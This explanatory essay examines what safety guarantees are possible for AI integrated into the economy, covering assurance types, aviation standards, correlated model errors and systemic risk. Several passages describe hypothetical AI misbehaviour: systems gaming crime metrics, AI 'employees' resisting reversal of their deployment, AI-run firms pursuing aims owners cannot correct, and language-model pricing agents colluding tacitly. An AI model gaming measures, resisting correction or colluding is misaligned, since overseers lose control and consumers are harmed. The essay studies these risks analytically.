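# Why no one can guarantee that AI built into the economy will avoid bad outcomes, and which guarantees are achievable

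## What a safety guarantee is and what it leaves out

Companies and public bodies are handing work to artificial intelligence (AI) in finance, software, public services and infrastructure. Some of these systems only draft text for a person to read, while others, called agents, take actions through tools, accounts or machines over many steps. An AI system is integrated into the economy once other systems, firms and people depend on its outputs. A fault in it can then do damage in places its operator never sees. Regulators, buyers and the public would like a guarantee that AI used in this way will cause no serious harm. Nobody can currently give a guarantee that broad. Engineers can give several narrower ones, but their limits are easy to miss.

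A guarantee is a justified claim that a stated system will meet a stated requirement, under stated assumptions and with a stated confidence. Assurance is the work of producing the evidence and argument that justify such a claim. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will avoid certain harmful behaviours, or show them no more often than, say, once in a million occasions on which it has to work. They acknowledge that much recent research has made AI more reliable, but an improvement without a justified bound on failures is not assurance.

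### The four parts

If the owner of a passenger lift in an office block says only that it is safe, the claim is too vague to check. A proper guarantee would name the system, in this case the car, ropes, brakes, motor and controller in that particular shaft, and a requirement, perhaps that the car never descends faster than a set speed. It would list assumptions, such as a load below the limit on the plate, an inspection every six months and nobody tampering with the brakes. It would also state a level of confidence, either as a number or as an inspector's reasoned opinion.

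A guarantee about a lift's speed doesn't cover a passenger stuck between floors for three hours. It also doesn't apply if twenty people squeeze into a car built for ten, because its assumptions no longer hold, and it doesn't cover the lift next door, which is a different system.

### Five kinds of guarantee

The strongest kind of guarantee is a proof that covers every case. An engineer can write the controller's logic as a mathematical object and prove that no sequence of button presses and door signals will run the motor while the door signal reads "open". A single such sequence or an error in the proof would invalidate the guarantee, but an accident might not. If a worn switch sends "closed" while the doors are open, the proof is still correct, but the assumption about the switch is wrong. Researchers have proofs of this kind for some neural networks. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report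 of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, cites ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for preventing mid-air collisions with unmanned aircraft. The report also warns that such proofs are hard to obtain for larger systems and need assumptions about the environment.

When an outcome depends on chance, a proof can bound its probability. Suppose that each of two brakes fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and that the failures are independent. Both fail together on at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 of demands, or one in a million. This bound allows for an occasional double failure, but a double failure within the first 1,000 demands would be a good reason to drop the claim, because its probability would be at most about 0.1% if the bound were true. The independence assumption would be the first thing to check, since two brakes with pads from the same bad batch tend to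 fail together.

A statistical estimate starts from counts in tests or use. If a lift's doors jam 20 times in 100,000 trips, the estimated rate is one in 5,000, and a statistician will put an interval around it. If the count were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. A jam rate well outside the interval on further trips of the same sort would count against the estimate. The method doesn't require knowing how the lift works, which makes it attractive for AI systems whose developers don't understand their inner workings. Its weakness is that catastrophes are rare, and sampling methods can miss rare events, as *Science of Safe AI* notes.

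An inspector who approves the lift after studying drawings, test results and maintenance records is making an argued judgement. Engineers call the structured, written form of such a judgement a safety case. This kind of guarantee is harder to refute because it makes no single prediction. One accident may not overturn it if the argument allowed for a small risk. Finding a hazard that nobody considered would overturn it, as would finding that a piece of evidence does not support the step in the argument that relies on it.

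Another kind of guarantee is a promise of conduct or compensation, such as a lift maintenance firm's promise to send an engineer within the hour or an insurer's promise to pay. The system it covers is the firm, and the requirement concerns what the firm does. Only a breach makes the promise false, and the lift can fall even if the firm does everything it promised. Such guarantees are old. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that the Code of Hammurabi, nearly 4,000 years ago, prescribed death for a builder whose badly made house fell in and killed its owner. The penalty gave builders a strong reason to take care, but it gave owners no estimate of whether their houses would stand.

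A software company that "guarantees" its AI product may mean any of the five. A customer who expects a proof and gets a refund policy has misread the contract, but the word "guarantee" makes that an easy mistake.

### Meeting the specification and having the right one

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Verification means checking that the system meets it. Validation means checking that the specification captures what people need. Suppose a lift's specification requires the car to return to the ground floor whenever the fire alarm sounds. Even if engineers verify that the lift always does this, it will carry its passengers into the fire when the fire starts on the ground floor.

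In aviation, validation has been weaker than verification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that verification failures have not caused any accidents in modern aircraft, although the industry relies mainly on code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, with very little mathematical proof. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to requirements validation, which may in turn involve the earlier steps of describing the environment and finding the hazards. The claim is sweeping, but their main example fits it. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic function that could push the aircraft's nose down, the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor.

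AI makes validation even harder because it takes over work that people used to do by judgement. Nobody has a complete specification for a fair decision on a benefit claim or for sound medical advice. *Science of Safe AI* argues that formal tools often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these can seldom be expressed mathematically.

Even a well-specified and well-tested system may fail if the situations it meets in use differ from those in which people tested it. This difference is called distribution shift. A lift tested with office workers, for example, may do badly in a hospital, where porters wheel in beds. *Science of Safe AI* observes that each new patient may differ from those in a medical AI's training data, and that statistical guarantees are brittle when the inputs change. An estimate that was accurate before the shift may no longer hold after it. Deployment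 can also cause the shift, because people adapt to a system and, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, use it in "off-label or imaginative ways".

### A model, a product, an economy

A model is the trained network on its own. A product adds instructions, tools, permissions, users and the firm's checks. A claim about the model does not carry over to the product, because hazards depend on the surroundings. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the house of someone who needs assistance. Aviation regulators accepted this principle long ago. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane. The developer of a general-purpose model seldom knows what its surroundings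 will be, so the firms that build products on it have to do the hazard analysis.

Safety guarantees for individual products do not add up to a guarantee for the whole economy, which is a different system from any of them. Bloomfield and Rushby list disasters that arose wholly or partly from unforeseen interactions among parts that were each working as required, including the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and the 2008 banking crisis. Products that share components can also fail together. *Science of Safe AI* notes that a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all choose unsafe actions because of the same fault in their decision-making software does more harm than one bad driver. The report also says that probabilistic guarantees are difficult to combine when reasoning about larger systems, especially those that mix AI with conventional software.

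### The aviation benchmark

Civil aviation offers one of the most demanding safety guarantees of any industry. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), covers catastrophic failure conditions, which would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Each should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, far too long for any test programme to observe.

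The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so it allowed systems one severe accident per ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). It then assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

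A large fleet can still have catastrophes when every failure condition meets the limit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. A condition exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time, and a hundred such conditions would produce about nine catastrophes on average. The FAA does not treat these values as expected accident rates, and it does not accept a calculation of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

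Much of the assurance of an aircraft's safety comes from design rules. Engineers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however improbable that is, and must design the aircraft so that the result is not catastrophic. If they cannot show that failures are independent, they must count them as one failure. The FAA lists eleven design techniques, including backup systems, separation of components, crew warnings and safety margins, and considers one technique alone seldom adequate. Exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical for complex, integrated systems, so manufacturers also control the development process by validating the requirements and verifying the design against them. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because decades of service have shown that the safety airlines achieve with all these methods together remains acceptable.

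Even this guarantee applies only to aircraft built, operated and maintained according to approved procedures. The external events that the analysis covers do not include sabotage. The analysis also assumes that crews will carry out reasonable tasks correctly, because the FAA considers it infeasible to assign a probability to crew error.

AI developers lack most of these supports. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that such a target requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning, where behaviour comes from training on examples. The Concorde calculation also relied on the aircraft having a physical boundary and on its makers being able to list the ways it might fail. No comparable list exists for an economy to which firms keep adding AI products, so a regulator who settled on a tolerable total risk would still not know how to divide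 it among the possible failures.

### How far integration has gone

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely with the question and who answers it. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In early May 2026, 19.8% said they had, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share reached 24.6% by early October, up from 17.3% the previous November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied. The share is much higher among firms with at least 250 employees, averaging 40.7% over the six surveys to 4 October, as Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior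 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over three years.

Agents matter more for safety because they act. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

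None of these figures measures integration itself, since a firm can use AI every week without anyone depending on the result. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) comes closer with its judgement, quoted in Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026), that integrated, high-intensity use in production is "still relatively low, even if rising rapidly". Most firms could probably still switch their AI off without much trouble. The growth in agents is at the largest firms, which tend to have the most customers and suppliers.

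### The guarantee people want and the ones on offer

When people ask whether AI in the economy is safe, they are asking about the whole. Suppliers mostly answer about a part. In late 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby examined corporate and national safety frameworks for AI and found only weak forms of assurance, such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. With the four parts set out, the distance is plain:

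| | What people want | What suppliers usually offer |
|---|---|---|
| System | The economy, with every AI product in it | One product, or one version of a model |
| Requirement | No catastrophic outcome | A pass on one test |
| Assumptions | As few as possible; careless and hostile users included | Use that resembles the test |
| Confidence | At least what aviation achieves | A score, often with no interval round it |

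Passing a well-chosen test is useful, but running more tests of the same kind on the same product improves only the bottom row.

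## The argument that integration creates risk no one can rule out

Developers test AI products one at a time, but the economy runs them together. The argument that this leaves a risk nobody can rule out has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms and public bodies give AI systems functions whose failure is costly.
2. Developers and auditors assure these systems one at a time, under assumptions about each system's inputs and surroundings.
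3. Integration breaks some of those assumptions.
4. So assurance of the parts does not add up to assurance of the whole.

Premise 1 is a matter of degree, and critics dispute how far it holds today. Premise 2 describes current practice fairly well. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, observes that even the European Union's AI Act is mainly about the properties of AI models and much less about whether the institutions that deploy them have the capacity and incentives to use them responsibly.

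The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose AI alarm, give a good example of a broken assumption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The software company Epic sells hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The validation data therefore contained a clue that would not exist when a hospital needed the prediction.

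That case involved a single product. When many products depend on each other, assumptions can fail in at least four more ways. The conclusion follows even if they don't fail every time, as long as they might and nobody has checked.

### Parts that work and a whole that fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that accidents can happen even when no part breaks. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged if anything in the plant went wrong. The computer did this when a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox. Catalyst happened to have just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed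 low, so the reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the atmosphere. More reliable components would not have prevented the accident, because every component had worked as specified.

Leveson concludes that safety is a property of whole systems. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability, the probability that it will meet its specification over time and under given conditions. But the engineer cannot say whether the valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to.

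AI products in different firms could combine in the same way, even if each does what its owner wants. For example, a company's AI purchasing agent could place an unusually large order to get a discount. The bank's fraud monitor could then freeze the company's account because of the order's size, causing that evening's payroll run to fail.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves a simple version of this point. Some forbidden outcomes require two abilities at once. Leaking salaries, for instance, requires both access to the payroll and a way to send messages outside the firm. An agent with only one of these abilities can't leak salaries, but two agents with one each can do it together, even if neither is malicious or badly designed. This deliberately minimal counterexample refutes the rule that safe parts always make a safe whole. It doesn't show how often real combinations are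 dangerous, and a firm that owns both agents could check the pair.

Checking gets harder as the number of products grows. A hundred products form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) recounts that software engineers have worked on this problem since at least the 1990s. They know that patches that pass validation individually can be unsafe together, and they have methods for testing combinations of settings. But these methods require someone who can run the products together, and the products belong to different firms, which seldom open their systems to each other.

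The arrangement of the parts also matters. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that when language models deliberate in turn, their joint answer can vary dramatically with the order in which they speak, and early judgements spread whether or not they are correct. These findings show that testing each model alone would miss such effects, but they do not establish the paper's broader conclusion that arrangement is the main factor in whether such systems are safe.

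How far a bad interaction spreads depends on how tightly the parts are connected. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of this after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises and criticises his theory. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly changes others, so trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, because the safety devices engineers add make these systems even more complex.

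Dulac and colleagues accept the two properties but deny that they make accidents inevitable. They object that Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy (duplicating parts), when engineers can also loosen the coupling. For example, air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Engineers usually choose tight coupling because it allows more functions or greater efficiency, but simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. If that is true of AI, the size of this risk depends on how firms connect their systems, which many firms have yet to decide.

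### One flaw shared by a hundred firms

Imagine 100 firms, each with an AI system that fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least one firm has a failure on roughly one day in ten. A day with ten or more failures is a different matter. The probability of exactly ten is the number of ways to choose ten firms out of 100, multiplied by the probability that those ten fail and the other 90 do not:

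C(100, 10) × 0.001¹⁰ × 0.999⁹⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷

The chance of eleven or more failures adds only about 1% to this, so the total is below 1 in 10¹⁶. The average wait for such a day would be more than ten thousand times the age of the universe.

If all 100 firms instead run one model with a shared flaw that is triggered on one day in 1,000, they all fail together about once every 2.7 years. Each firm still fails on one day in 1,000, so no firm could notice the difference in its own tests or records. The average across all the firms is also unchanged, at 0.1 failures a day. But failing together matters wherever firms can stand in for one another. If one payment company goes down, shops can switch to another only if that one is still running.

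An overseer could easily mistake the dangerous arrangement for the better one, because about 69% of years pass without a single failure when the flaw is shared, while at least one failure occurs on about 35 days a year when failures are independent.

Real firms would lie somewhere in between, but even a small shared risk makes mass failure much more likely. Suppose that only 1% of each firm's failures come from the common flaw. All 100 firms then fail together about once in 274 years. That is rare, but hundreds of billions of times as likely as a day with ten failures under full independence. A regulator who assumed full independence would therefore greatly underestimate the risk of a mass failure, even though 99% of each firm's failures were independent.

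Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is the usual reason backups fail. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the O-ring seals off newly installed oil plugs. Having three engines protects an aircraft against a random fault in one of them, but not against the same mistake made on all three.

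A similar problem arises when developers use several safety techniques, or several AI systems, to check each other. Dung and Mai point out that every technique for keeping AI from causing harm has conditions in which it may fail. Developers therefore combine techniques, but how much protection this gives depends on how correlated the failures are. Correlated failure can also be hard to see in a group of similar agents. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that the agents may all reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, which a human supervisor will read as several successful checks. How often today's models err together has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the arithmetic above.

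### Systems that change the conditions of their own tests

When enough firms adopt an AI system, their use of it can itself cause distribution shift.

For example, a bank might test a trading system on ten years of market prices that resulted mostly from orders by other kinds of trader. Once many banks run similar systems, each system reacts to prices that the others have just moved. A small fall can trigger sales that cause a larger fall, which triggers more sales. The test may have been accurate for the earlier market, but it doesn't show how the system will behave in this new one. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a case from before the current generation of AI, the Flash Crash of 2010, which observers blame partly on high-speed trading by computers.

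Feedback can also spoil the measurements that people use to check on a system. *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), centres on this problem. It distinguishes goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, from the harder goals behind them, such as preventing crime. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, and some strategies reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. Christiano expects people to notice this at first and choose a better measure. As systems grow more complex, he expects finding better measures to become too hard for unaided people, who will hand that task to machine learning too. An assurance case that relies on the crime figures would then look stronger as policing got worse.

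People also adjust their behaviour. Leveson warns that safety defences tend to decay when managers are under pressure to cut costs, even if nobody decides to abandon them. Before the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, managers had cut refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. A similar leak the year before had not been catastrophic. Each saving moved the plant closer to a state in which any slight error could cause a major accident. The same could happen at a firm whose staff check an AI system's work. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in a thousand cases will start to skim, and a manager will question whether the firm needs so many of them. The original assurance may have assumed careful review, and nobody will have recorded when the reviews stopped being careful.

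Christiano also describes a possible cascade. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack puts some automated systems in situations unlike those they were trained on, and they fail. Their failures move conditions further from what other systems were trained on, and those systems fail in turn. This combines feedback with common-cause failure. Testing under ordinary conditions reveals little about this risk, because every system may perform well until the first shock.

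### Dependence that competition makes hard to reverse

A plan to switch off a faulty AI system works only if someone can bear the cost of doing so, and competition could gradually make that cost too high. One firm delegates decisions to AI because the results are cheaper or faster, and its rivals follow so as not to lose customers. The people who used to do the work leave. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms and workers will also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, even before it can. Suppliers and customers adapt to the new speed. By the time a serious fault appears, stopping may cost the firm more than continuing to use the faulty system.

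Christiano applies the same reasoning to countries, arguing that a state that sharply slowed AI would fall behind economically and militarily. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared advanced AI to 100 billion employees who do nearly all the work. Society would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees, who don't want the change reversed, would be powerful enough to prevent it. The employees' resistance requires AI systems with aims of their own, but society could lose its alternatives through ordinary commercial dependence alone.

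The mathematician Andrew Critch describes a longer scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. Highly automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, forming what he calls a production web. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can make a legal case that consumers are suffering. Countries with strict rules lose business, so they relax the rules. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive, and by then people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down.

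Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep pace instead of dropping out, and it ends the same way. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest carry on, and it hardly matters who is in front. Competitive pressure keeps the economic process going in the same way, so correcting or shutting down one company's AI would not stop it. But competition alone does not produce the ending, because a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate everything, keep up with its rivals and still spend its profits as people wished. The ending also depends on companies having systems that pursue something else, and on owners who fail to notice or cannot correct it.

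Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument, and parts of it hold even if AI systems never rebel. They say that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work and think for them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages, and with them most of their influence as customers. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make it harder for people to resist losing influence.

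The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but no longer direct the economy, or absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. They think that either could become permanent, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent and no defining event. A developer would therefore not find it by testing one model before release.

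This chain of reasoning concerns a future economy, and few observations support it so far. The steady labour share is evidence that the displacement had not happened in the period the figures cover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while humanity gradually loses power. That assumption may not hold, because AI needs factories, power stations and paying customers, and a society in which most people were losing their income might not keep supplying them. The early steps matter most for the narrower question of guarantees, because they are ordinary business decisions that are enough to make withdrawing AI expensive.

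### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, over decades. Electric dynamos had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

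They think that adoption is slowest where failure would do the most harm. When they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, they found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and none used modern methods. They think this is because complex models, such as the sepsis tool, are hard to validate, which makes organisations and regulators cautious. People need to see a system work well in less important tasks before they trust it with consequential decisions. If they are right, premise 1 is true of far fewer systems than the argument implies.

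They also believe that existing controls work. Firms can audit AI systems, monitor them and give them no more access than a task requires, and badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Races to cut safety costs have been common in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and regulation ended them by making firms pay for their accidents. Among self-driving car companies, cautious Waymo prospered, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced new curbs on trading. For dangers that nobody foresees, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning that society prepares to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause.

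A related objection is that no economy ever had the guarantee that people now want from AI. Nobody proved in advance that railways, electricity or the internet would avoid disaster, and banking crises happened without AI. The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks the lack of a guarantee is enough reason to reject a technology, because they would have had to reject these too. It is weaker against the claim that AI removes protections that earlier economies relied on without having to prove anything. Defenders of the argument can point to three such protections.

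In a loosely connected economy, people often have time to spot a failure and contain it, but integration can leave them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to oversee. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that few tasks need superhuman speed. For those that do, such as nuclear reactor control, they say engineers already use narrow automatic tools while people control the overall system. This is a fair description of reactors but less reassuring about markets, where a firm may gain from being faster than its rivals even when the task doesn't require speed.

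Integration can also reduce variety in decision-making. If copies of one model replace a hundred loan officers who make different mistakes, the copies may all make the same mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They warn that a weakness in a model can be exploited in every application that relies on it, and compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They use this to argue against policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies, but the same weakness would arise without any policy if customers all chose the best model.

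Human judgement can also prevent accidents. Dulac and colleagues note many cases in which operators did so by ignoring the prescribed procedure. The reactor computer in England could not depart from its instructions, but a human operator who knew that catalyst had just been added might have left the water running. People are an imperfect safeguard, though. The accident at Three Mile Island happened because the operators followed their instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep making the important decisions, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. But they concede that if a person must approve every action, either that person tends to approve them without real scrutiny or a less safe competitor wins.

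Their confidence in markets and regulators depends on being able to trace harm to its source. They attribute the poor record of social media to the difficulty of doing this. After a car crash, the faulty product is usually easy to identify, but researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms have done to society. Harm from interactions and feedback would often be similarly hard to trace. Without a defective product to blame, no firm would have an obvious reason to change.

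Much of the disagreement is about how quickly organisations hand over consequential decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators could act too late if adoption were very rapid, but in 2025 they had seen no example of such rapid adoption in consequential work. The 2026 surveys contain some support for each side, since most executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity, but the use of agents was growing quickly at the largest organisations.

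### Why a missing guarantee does not make harm likely

The example of the 100 firms also shows how little follows from the argument alone. Suppose an inspector knows that each firm fails on one day in 1,000 but not how the failures are related. If the failures always fall on different days, ten or more firms will never fail on the same day. If they always come in groups of exactly ten, the average of 0.1 failures a day means that ten firms fail together once in 100 days, or three or four times a year, which is the maximum possible. The inspector can't rule out either case from the individual rates alone.

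So the inspector can neither certify nor condemn the whole without knowing how the failures are connected, which better data on any single firm would not show. The argument concludes no more than this. Claiming that mass failure is likely would mean picking a point in the range without evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about estimates of catastrophic AI risk. An insurer can price car accidents because many have happened, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, by which they mean that the true risk might turn out to be zero. Interactions and common-cause failures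 are less speculative because engineers have seen both in older technology, but no one knows how often they will cause serious harm in an economy full of AI.

People often draw stronger conclusions from the argument than its premises support. Each needs something more:

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the premises |
|---|---|
| Nobody has ruled out serious harm | No one has assured the whole economy directly, without going through the parts |
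| Serious harm is likely | Evidence on how often AI systems fail together or interact badly, and how far the damage spreads |
| AI makes the economy more dangerous than it was | A comparison with the human errors and older software that AI replaces |
| The harm would be permanent | Reasons to think that people could not withdraw or recover |
| Firms should stop integrating AI | A judgement that the risk outweighs the benefits, and that stopping is possible |

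The first of these conclusions has the strongest support, because nobody even has a complete list of the AI systems in the economy and the connections between them. But it is still a claim about present knowledge. No one has proved mathematically that assuring a large system is impossible, and engineers can sometimes limit the effects of failures without foreseeing every cause. As Dulac and colleagues remark, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink the ship.

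## What experiments and incidents show about AI systems acting together

The 100 firms in the earlier example could fail independently or all at once, and each firm's own record would look the same either way. To learn where real AI systems fall between these extremes, we have to observe several of them together. Researchers have done this in experiments, mostly small simulations. In the summer of 2026, AI companies also disclosed accidents that were in effect unplanned experiments.

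### How often different models make the same mistake

A firm that worries about common-cause failure may buy its AI from two suppliers, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. Most of its data came from two public leaderboards, which record how each model answered a set of multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. Stanford University's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

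Two good models will often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random picks would match about 13% of the time, and the average pair matched 42% of the time.

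Common origins explain part of this. On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often, and two with the same basic architecture about 8 points more. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. Kim and colleagues estimated from a regression that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. So a firm that buys the two best models may get less variety than one that buys two mediocre ones. A model from Google and one from the software company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions and gave the same wrong answer almost every time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

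This weakens a common safeguard, having one model check another. Suppose a firm flags every case in which two models disagree, and the second model is wrong on half of the four-option questions that the first gets wrong. If wrong answers matched at random, 1/2 × 1/3, or about 17%, of the first model's errors would get through. At the average rate at which wrong answers match on Helm, 30% would. The check would still catch 70% of errors, so it is worth having, but nearly twice as many would get through as a firm that assumed random matches would expect. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake.

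The researchers then simulated a job market. Twenty models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If n firms ranked applicants independently and at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be 0.75ⁿ, or 24% for five firms and 0.3% for twenty. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% of applicants would get no interviews, however many firms there were. When each of 20 firms used a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews.

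That is more than 60 times the rate under independence, but only part of the excess is a fault. Twenty competent recruiters would also reject many of the same applicants, those who couldn't do the job, and the random baseline doesn't account for merit. Kim and colleagues also mention theoretical work in which a single shared model benefits applicants on average, because those who get offers have more employers to choose from.

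The leaderboard figures may overstate shared weaknesses too. If an answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong together, which would make errors seem to overlap most among the best models. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Errors overlapped more as accuracy rose, so the errors of today's more accurate models may overlap even more, but that is an extrapolation.

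These figures do not measure the likelihood of a mass failure, because Kim and colleagues put the same question to every model, while firms use their models for different tasks at different times. A shared weakness makes many firms fail on the same day only if something triggers it at all of them, such as news they all react to or a software update they all install. Nobody has measured how often such triggers occur. The experiment does rule out the assumption that models from different suppliers fail independently.

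### Agents that keep prices high without an agreement

Agents can also produce a bad result together when none of them makes a mistake. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing sellers. In the basic version, two agents each chose a price in every round. Each could see past prices and its own sales and profits, and could save notes for later rounds. The agents could not send each other messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. Even so, they quickly reached prices and profits above the level competition would produce. The August 2026 revision has the same central finding and includes its extension to auctions.

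Economists explain such outcomes by the threat of a price war. Suppose that n sellers of the same product share a profit of 100 a day while they all charge a high price. A seller who undercuts the others takes the whole 100 for one day. Then the others cut their prices as well, and nobody earns anything afterwards. If a seller values each day's profit at δ times the previous day's, where δ is between 0 and 1, keeping to the high price is worth

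100/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 100 / (n(1 − δ))

Undercutting is worth 100, so the high price lasts if δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. This means δ must be at least 0.5 with two sellers and at least 0.9 with ten, so ten sellers must care much more about the future than two.

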